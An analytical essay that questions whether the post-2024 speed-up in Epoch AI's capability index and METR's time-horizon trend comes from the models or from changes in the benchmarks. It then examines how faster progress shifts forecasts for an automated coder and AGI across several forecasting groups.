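The ECI and the time horizon both show faster progress from around 2024. Lewis suspects that some or all of this speed-up may come from the tests rather than from a change in the models. Companies began releasing reasoning models at about the same time as researchers released many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the tasks on which the new models were strongest.

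An index can accelerate because its mix of tests changes, even if no ability is improving faster. Suppose models improve at constant rates of 20 points a year in reasoning and 5 points a year in everything else. If reasoning makes up 30% of the index, the index rises by 9.5 points a year. If new tests increase that share to 70%, it rises by 15.5 points a year, about 1.6 times as fast. Epoch AI doesn't reweight its index by date, but strong models score near full marks on many old tests, so mainly the newer tests distinguish them.

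Lewis looked for signs of this in the slopes in Epoch AI's formula, which are estimates of how sharply each benchmark separates models. Benchmarks from 2024 onwards had slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as earlier ones. The ratio rose to about 2 when he removed a penalty that pulls the estimated slopes towards zero.

The results from Epoch AI's other measures loosely fit Lewis's account. WeirdML showed no acceleration. It is a single benchmark, so its mix of tests never changed, and its slope is fairly low. But it has so little data from before the bend that it is weak support. In the mathematics index, the only benchmark from before 2024 has a slope 30% to 40% lower than the others, and the bend looks smaller than in the ECI. Lewis admits he may be seeing what he wants to see there.

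For METR's measure, he points to where the suite moves from its collection of very short tasks to HCAST. Many HCAST tasks require a chain of small steps, so small differences in reliability compound. If a model improves from 90% to 95% on each step, its success on a ten-step task rises from 35% to 60%. A steadily improving model could therefore gain slowly on the short tasks and quickly on the long ones. Models' raw scores do start rising faster once they reach about 25%, roughly where the short tasks run out.

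Changing the data so that Opus 4.6 passes all the short tasks it failed lowers its estimated 50% horizon by about a quarter, which is another sign that the two collections behave differently. Failures on short tasks flatten the fitted curve. Removing them makes the curve steeper, so it drops below 50% at a shorter task length. Passing more tasks can therefore make a model look worse, so the measure clearly has a problem where the two collections meet.

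Lewis says his analysis is far from conclusive. Newer benchmarks might separate models more sharply, and Epoch AI's method might correctly account for that. Older benchmarks might also have low slopes because most of the models tested are recent and score near the maximum. His choice of 2024 as the dividing line was somewhat arbitrary, and he had to look up some benchmarks' release dates himself.

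Steeper slopes alone wouldn't create a false acceleration either. In Epoch AI's formula, a rise from 40% to 60% counts as 0.8 units of capability on a benchmark with a slope of 1, but only 0.4 units if the slope is 2. The hypothesis therefore requires that the new tests favoured reasoning models in a way that a single capability score can't properly represent. This is plausible because the ECI assumes one number can describe each model, but nobody has shown how large the effect was.

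### Replies to Lewis

One commenter on the essay said that basically everyone who works on these metrics agrees with Lewis. Jean-Stanislas Denain, who co-wrote Epoch AI's paper on the index, and METR's Tom Cunningham both commented on drafts, although Lewis says this doesn't mean they agree with him. Most of the comments address his general argument rather than the artefact hypothesis.

A scale can become more credible by predicting results that its designers didn't use to build it. For example, Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line between the index and the logarithm of METR's horizons for about 60% of the models, and it predicted the horizons of the others well. A reader of the essay's LessWrong version cited this link as evidence that the two measures capture something real. Lewis replied that it supports the ranking of models, but not claims about how much better one model is than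 another.

The link also suggests that equal steps on the index don't represent very different amounts of whatever METR measures, since a straight line wouldn't otherwise have fitted so well. But two measures with the same fault can also agree with each other, and Lewis thinks these two have the same fault. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* makes a similar point about combining tests, warning that 20 overlapping benchmarks may provide only about three independent pieces of evidence.

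Comparing forecasts with later results can also help show acceleration. According to Ho and colleagues, someone who had extended the index's trend in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the next year's models. That error is real whatever a point on the index means, but either a change in the models or a change in the tests could have caused it.

Another LessWrong reader said Lewis should take the logarithm of the time horizon, which turns its curve into a straight line. Lewis answered that we can't learn from such a chart whether capability is proportional to the horizon or to its logarithm. He is right, but METR already measures acceleration in doublings, and its doubling time is 89 days for models since 2024, compared with 196 days over the longer record. The calculation for Opus 4.6 is a good reason not to judge a model by the minutes it adds, but it isn't a reason to doubt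 that the doubling time has shortened. If progress had been steady, a doubling since 2024 would have to represent less than half as much ability as a typical doubling over the whole record.

The best defence of METR's measure is that human working time matters in its own right. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* is nearly as sceptical as Lewis about most benchmarks, but it makes an exception for measures with natural units, including time horizons, companies' profits from AI agents, and how much faster people work with AI. If someone wants to know how quickly models are taking on longer software tasks, an answer in hours is useful even if hours don't track ability. The join in METR's tasks would also be less of a concern, because the time horizon would still have doubled even if that doubling was easier to achieve than others.

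This defence has limits. METR's tasks are all self-contained, so METR (2026) can't establish whether a three-year horizon would mean doing a three-year project alone or with regular feedback from a manager. Different reasonable ways of extending the set of tasks could also produce quite different trends.

Even people who measure in hours can disagree about the shape of the trend. METR uses the same success rate for tasks of every length. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* accepts that horizons measured this way are probably growing exponentially, but argues that we should instead compare models with human performance, and that a horizon measured that way is probably growing hyperbolically, which would make it infinite at a finite date. METR also mentions a good argument that AGI would have an infinite horizon, in which case horizons must eventually grow faster than exponentially.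 Some future acceleration in hours may therefore come from the scale placing AGI at infinity.

An EA Forum commenter objected that even temperature is less simple than Lewis suggests. Cooling something by one degree is much harder near absolute zero than at room temperature, so a degree doesn't always represent the same amount of what an engineer cares about. The commenter recommended choosing the outcome that matters and building a model that predicts it from things we can measure. This seems like good advice for AI, and it makes finding one true scale of capability less important.

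### Claims that don't need an interval scale

If Lewis is right, many useful claims about AI remain, but some of the most popular ones don't.

| Claim | Does it survive? |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 does better than Opus 4.5 on METR's tasks | Yes, because it only ranks them |
| A model had finished Pokémon FireRed by July 2026 | Yes, because it gives a date for a specific achievement |
| The horizon on METR's tasks has doubled faster since 2024 | Yes, as a claim about hours on those tasks |
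| General ability has improved twice as fast since 2024 | No, because it compares amounts of ability |
| We are halfway to AGI | No, for the same reason |

Delays measured in months also remain valid. To say that one company reached another's level eight months later, we only need to know when its model caught up. METR's pilot on fine-tuning scripts remains valid too, because it compared how many hours people with different models needed to reach the same result.

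The lack of an interval scale would be a more serious problem for Anthropic's safety threshold, because there would then be no fact about whether the pace of overall capabilities has doubled. METR's estimate of 1.9 would still describe how fast the company's models gained points on AECI. Outsiders could check the threshold if Anthropic named an index, kept its tests fixed, and defined the doubling in points on that index. The threshold would then be a convention, as many legal limits are, but people could agree on whether the company had crossed it.

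Lewis recommends replacing broad questions with specific ones. To assess the risk from AI hacking, he would look at recorded incidents, insurance premiums and newly reported software vulnerabilities, as well as tests of models. None of these measures is perfect, but people can understand what a rise in each one means.

He thinks scales can be useful and that some are better than others. People can often rank large gaps even when they can't measure them. Almost everyone would agree, for example, that the United States is further from North Korea than from Iceland in how democratic it is. Similarly, we might reasonably believe that models improved more in one period than in another if the difference was very large. An estimated doubling on a scale of uncertain spacing is weaker evidence than a very large difference, and a speed-up of 1.4 times is weaker still.

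### How to detect an artefact

We can find out whether a change in tests caused the bend without settling what capability is. Ho and colleagues repeated their fit with random benchmarks removed, but this doesn't answer the question, because they checked the average pace of progress, not the bend, and random removal leaves roughly the same mix of old and new tests. It would be more useful to remove benchmarks by age and subject. If the bend remained after removing most of the newer mathematics and coding tests, Lewis's explanation would look much weaker. If it disappeared, his explanation would have some support, although he warns that using less data could also hide a real change.

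A simulation could avoid that difficulty. Researchers would simulate models whose reasoning and other abilities each improve at a constant rate, and test them on simulated versions of the real benchmarks, with the same difficulties, slopes, subjects and pattern of missing results. They would then use Epoch AI's method to turn the scores into an index. If the index's growth rate regularly doubled in 2024, the tests alone could explain the observed acceleration. If it rose only by a factor of 1.2, most of the acceleration would need another cause. Ho and colleagues' existing simulations can't test this because they give each model only one ability.

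METR could check its measure by fitting separate curves to the short and long tasks, or by adding tasks from a single collection that take from a few seconds to several hours. Testing the models from 2022 to 2025 on those new tasks would show whether the bend in the trend remains when the short and long tasks come from the same collection.

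## Whether faster progress brings the AGI date closer

Even if those checks confirmed that the bend in METR's trend is real, a forecaster would need more than the new rate to estimate when AGI will arrive. She would have to choose a threshold, the level on the measure she thinks corresponds to AGI or to a milestone on the way. She would also have to assume that the rate will last until models reach that level, and allow extra time for any necessary abilities the measure leaves out.

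### Doublings to a month and a year

METR can't reliably measure 50% time horizons above 16 hours, so we start the calculation there. A working month (167 hours) is 3.4 doublings away, since log₂(167/16) ≈ 3.4, and a working year (2,000 hours) is about seven. The table uses METR's doubling times for models since 2024 (89 days) and since 2019 (196 days), plus the four months (122 days) that Kokotajlo assumed in April 2026.

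| Threshold | Doublings from 16 hours | At 89 days | At 122 days | At 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working month | 3.4 | 10 months | 14 months | 22 months |
| Working year | 7.0 | 20 months | 28 months | 45 months |
| Three working years | 8.6 | 25 months | 34 months | 55 months |

Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, has a horizon of at least 16 hours. Counting from that release, models would reach a horizon of one working year around the end of 2027 at the fastest rate and the start of 2030 at the slowest. Raising the threshold from one working year to three adds 1.6 doublings, which take five months at the fastest rate and ten at the slowest. A faster rate therefore brings the date closer and makes it depend less on the choice of threshold.

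The projected date of AGI depends on how capable models already are, as well as how fast they are improving. In 2025, a METR researcher projected in *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* that AI would do month-long software tasks by the end of 2027 if the recent trend continued, or by the end of 2029 at the long-run rate. Extrapolating from Mythos Preview at the long-run rate now gives early 2028. Models are already almost two years ahead of the slower projection, whatever happens to the rate from here.

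The same researcher advises against extending these lines much past one month. Beyond that point, AI might speed progress up by automating much of AI research, and limits on computing power might slow it down around 2030. A month-long task here is something like a new employee's first project, which is far from running a research programme. So the month-long figures in the table are more trustworthy than the others, but less informative about AGI.

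### From a time horizon to an automated coder

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts a series of milestones that ends in superintelligence. One of the earliest is the automated coder, which is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

The forecasting model measures progress in effective compute, which is roughly the computing power a company would need to train an equally capable AI system with a fixed set of methods. Bigger training runs and better methods both raise it. The forecasters estimate how much effective compute an automated coder requires, then simulate how quickly companies will reach that amount as AI does a growing share of the research.

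The forecasters at first defined the requirement for an automated coder by time horizon alone, so they had to decide how long that horizon should be. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* reports that in April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. He cut the required horizon from three years to one, which brought the date forward by about half a year, perhaps a third of the change.

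Most of the rest probably came from the doubling time, which he had previously estimated at five and a half months. Lifland's median moved about as far, from early 2032 to mid-2030, and the update mentions no change to his threshold. But Lifland's date was further away, so more doublings remained and shortening each one moved the date more.

The forecasters also disagree about whether each doubling will be easier than the last. There is some reason to expect this. Someone who can manage a two-year project can probably manage a four-year one, while going from one-minute tasks to one-hour tasks may require several new skills. The model applies this assumption to effective compute, but the effect is easier to see in months. Here the first doubling from 16 hours takes four months:

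| Each later doubling takes | Time to a working year (7 doublings) | Time to 33 working years (12 doublings) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the one before | 21 months | 29 months |
| The same time | 28 months | 48 months |
| 10% more time than the one before | 38 months | 86 months |

In the first row, all the remaining doublings take only 40 months in total, however many there are, so even an infinite threshold would be reached within that time. Kwa warns on METR's website that the model's version of this assumption can move the predicted arrival of the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050. There is little data on which value is right, because the relevant doublings haven't happened yet.

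### From uplift and revenue to the same milestone

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project called these "huge weaknesses" and added two other ways to set the requirement.

One forecasting method uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so the forecasters assume that the amount above 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. The amount above 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

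The threshold matters less here. In the full model, an automated coder's uplift is 32, and using that figure instead of 20 would add less than four months. But the result depends heavily on how much AI helps now, and people disagree about that.

| Current uplift | Where the figure comes from | Time to an uplift of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Kokotajlo's rough lower bound, based on METR's developer trial | 44 months |
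| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | 21 months |
| 4 | Anthropic's staff survey, April 2026 | 13 months |

The growth rate is also uncertain. In Anthropic's surveys, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the amount above 1 doubled about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this doubling time to about three and a half months because Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower. He reasonably argues that staff who exaggerate by a constant amount wouldn't distort the rate much. But the two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the earlier one is a median for people selected for heavy use of Claude Code and the later one is a geometric mean.

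The other addition is a forecast based on revenue. The leading AI company's annualised revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point gain on the ECI, which is about a year's progress. The forecasters extend this relationship to the revenue they think the company would have when it first built an automated coder. If that revenue were 20 times today's, the company would reach it in 16 months at tenfold growth a year, or in 20 months at sixfold growth, which is closer to what they expect. But revenue can grow for reasons unrelated to capability, such as a company devoting more of its computing power to customers.

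All three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo found this striking because he had guessed the inputs without working out the results, and it made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is only modest support, because the same person chose the inputs and the same simulation turned them into dates. Lifland had also seen results from a simple version of the uplift method before he chose his own inputs for it.

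The forecasters then adjust the model's results for what it leaves out. Lifland expects shortages of training data to cause some delay, and also allows for mistakes in the model. He similarly moved the previous model's date for a similar milestone from December 2028 to 2030, and now thinks 2030 looks closer to the truth. Brendan Halstead, another forecaster, lowered the current model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%.

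### Benchmarks plus gaps

Lifland had earlier worked with Nikola Jurkovic, another AI forecaster, to develop a method that estimates this extra time explicitly, which he calls "benchmarks plus gaps". In February 2025, Kokotajlo cited their argument as his main reason for moving his median for AGI from 2027 to 2028.

The forecaster starts by choosing an endpoint. Lifland chose AI that would make AI algorithms improve five times as fast as they would without post-2024 AI. He thought AI could do this if it took over nearly all research engineering and chose experiments at least as well as a typical researcher at a leading company.

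Next, the forecaster extrapolates the most relevant benchmark until models reach its maximum score. Lifland used METR's RE-Bench and gave roughly even odds that this would happen by the end of 2025. He then listed the gaps that would remain between such a model and his endpoint: handling longer projects, larger codebases, and tasks with slower or vaguer feedback, and being much cheaper or faster than people. He estimated how long each gap would take to close at 2024's pace, then adjusted for changes in computing power and for AI's help with research. He concluded that models could plausibly reach the endpoint by the end of 2028.

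This method shows why faster benchmark progress might barely change the date. Suppose a benchmark will take 12 months to saturate and the gaps another 24 to close. If models start improving twice as fast on the benchmark alone, the total falls from 36 months to 30. If the gaps also close twice as fast, it falls to 18.

One programmer who read the argument objected that the gaps will close more slowly than benchmark scores rise, because companies improve what they can measure and abilities that are hard to measure lag behind. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could beat this programmer in a coding contest but couldn't do the programmer's job for a day. Lifland himself called the gap estimates the most important and uncertain part of the argument. The objection still applies to judgement and other hard-to-score abilities, but it looks weaker for long coding projects, which agents were taking on by the end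 of 2025.

Another objection was that RE-Bench tests fairly straightforward engineering, and that automating this engineering might speed up only the less important part of research if AGI requires new concepts. Lifland replied that engineering and conceptual work are hard to separate, because researchers have to build and run experiments to develop a new concept. He agreed that his method would be less informative if most progress came from rare conceptual breakthroughs.

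### Whether the fast rate will last

Some forecasters think the fast progress since 2024 came from a one-time opportunity. Reinforcement learning used to take up a tiny part of training budgets, so companies could use far more of it at little cost.

If a company spends $100 million on ordinary training and $1 million on reinforcement learning, spending 100 times as much on reinforcement learning raises the total only from $101 million to $200 million. Another hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning spending would raise the total to $10.1 billion. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI trends, estimated in October 2025 that companies had scaled up reinforcement learning about a millionfold while at most doubling their total training costs. They can't repeat that increase at a similar cost.

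Even a temporary speed-up would bring the date closer. If the horizon doubles every three and a half months for two years and then returns to doubling every seven, horizons at the end of those two years will be about 11 times as long as under the slower trend, which would need another two years to reach the same length. The date would move later again only if progress fell below its old rate.

If this argument is right, progress should slow once reinforcement learning becomes a large share of training costs, which some of its supporters expected in 2026 or 2027. Epoch AI's index showed no sign of a slowdown by September 2026. METR also found that faster growth in training compute didn't cause Anthropic's acceleration. That counts against the argument too, though a company could shift compute towards reinforcement learning without its total compute growing any faster.

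Others expect AI to sustain the fast rate by speeding up research. Zvi quotes Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's automation data, in which Claude leads most of the company's research by mid-2027 and research is plausibly close to fully automated by the end of that year. Zvi also notes that informed people had underestimated the effect. Greenblatt, for example, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

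The main counterargument is that research gets harder. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises an analysis by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that AI progress has accelerated but each further unit of progress costs more. They conclude that new ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

AI's help can sustain acceleration only if it speeds up research by more than the work needed for each improvement grows. If each generation of models makes research 1.5 times as fast but the next improvement takes 1.3 times as much work, each generation arrives in 13% less time than the one before. If we swap those numbers, each generation takes 15% longer, even though AI is still helping a great deal.

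Reinforcement learning probably better explains the speed-up in 2024 and early 2025, when AI did little to help researchers. AI's own contribution looks more important in late 2026, at least at Anthropic. It could take over from reinforcement learning and keep progress fast, even if the first argument is right about reinforcement learning. But the evidence for AI's contribution comes mostly from one company over about a year, so we don't know how long it can outpace the rising difficulty of research.

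### Forecasts for different arrivals

Forecasters revised their dates in different directions, even though they all knew about the benchmarks showing fast progress. Between August 2025 and July 2026, the median date for the first "weakly general AI" on the forecasting website Metaculus moved later, from April 2027 to August 2028. The AI Futures Project's dates moved earlier during 2026.

Part of the contrast comes from the choice of period. Kokotajlo's median date for AGI moved later by a year between August 2025 and January 2026, then in April moved earlier by about a year and a half, to roughly mid-2029. Over almost the same period that the Metaculus figures cover, it moved earlier by only about six months.

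The definitions also differ a lot. Metaculus sets several conditions that an automated coder doesn't have to meet. One system has to pass a kind of Turing test, answer common-sense questions, do well on the mathematics sections of the SAT (an American university entrance exam) and learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge from less than 100 hours of play. Its training data may include no more than a handful of SAT papers. Companies have little reason to build a frontier model under that restriction, so the date may partly depend on when someone decides to meet the conditions.

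Metaculus also has a question with a more demanding definition of "general AI", which requires the system to assemble a complicated model car, among other things. In July 2026, the median forecast for that question was October 2032, about four years later than for the less demanding definition. Changing the definition therefore moves the date three times as much as the 16-month revision did.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports much later dates. Its panel defined AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

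| Forecaster and date | What has to arrive | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| Lifland, April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2030 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | General AI | October 2032 |
| Expert panel, April–May 2026 | AI better than strong professionals in every desk job | 2050, if before 2100 |

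The panel and Kokotajlo disagree mostly about how soon AI will reach AGI, not about how to define it. Kokotajlo defines AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is about as demanding as the panel's definition, but his date is roughly 20 years earlier.

Experts' answers also depend on how the question is worded. The 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI asked 2,778 researchers when AI could outperform people at everything. The median date for a 50% chance of this was 23 years away when the question was about tasks and 92 years away when it was about occupations, although an occupation is largely a collection of tasks.

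The AI Futures Project's forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, while Metaculus forecasters have to consider that possibility, so the two groups could agree completely about the technology and still give different dates. This difference had become important by November, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a voluntary slowdown and several other companies had supported him, according to The Indian Express.

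### Revisions after METR's report

On 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project released an update that forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Such an AI can fully automate coding and has research judgement comparable to the best human AI researcher's. According to therandomarchivist's *2027*, all six of the project's forecasters thought it likely to arrive that year, and one of their extrapolations gave a median of July 2027 and a 65% chance by the end of the year.

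Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* quotes Lifland as saying his previous median was about 2030. Kokotajlo had put the chance of acceleration like that of 2026 at only about 4%. The forecasters gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

A doubled rate of progress can't explain the whole revision. Mid-2030 was about 43 months away, and halving that gives late summer 2028. Lifland had already assumed some acceleration, so doubling the old pace should have moved his date by even less. To get to 2027, he has to expect progress to speed up further, or believe that models are closer to the threshold than he had thought. The new date therefore depends on whether AI's help can outpace the rising difficulty of research, which is unresolved.

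Zvi agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also thinks many people were correcting an earlier mistake, since the companies had been describing rapid internal progress for months.

In October, before METR's report, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark moved his most likely year for AI to start fully improving itself from 2028 to 2027. He did so after seeing new evidence on research judgement, the ability he had expected to hold AI back. therandomarchivist describes results from TasteVal, which tests whether models choose worthwhile experiments. On a measure based on the computing power used for experiments, performance had recently doubled about every three months. On a stricter measure, the quality of the final result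 for a fixed budget, the doubling time was 14.6 months. If AI needs three more doublings in research judgement, at these rates they would take about nine months on the first measure and more than three and a half years on the second.
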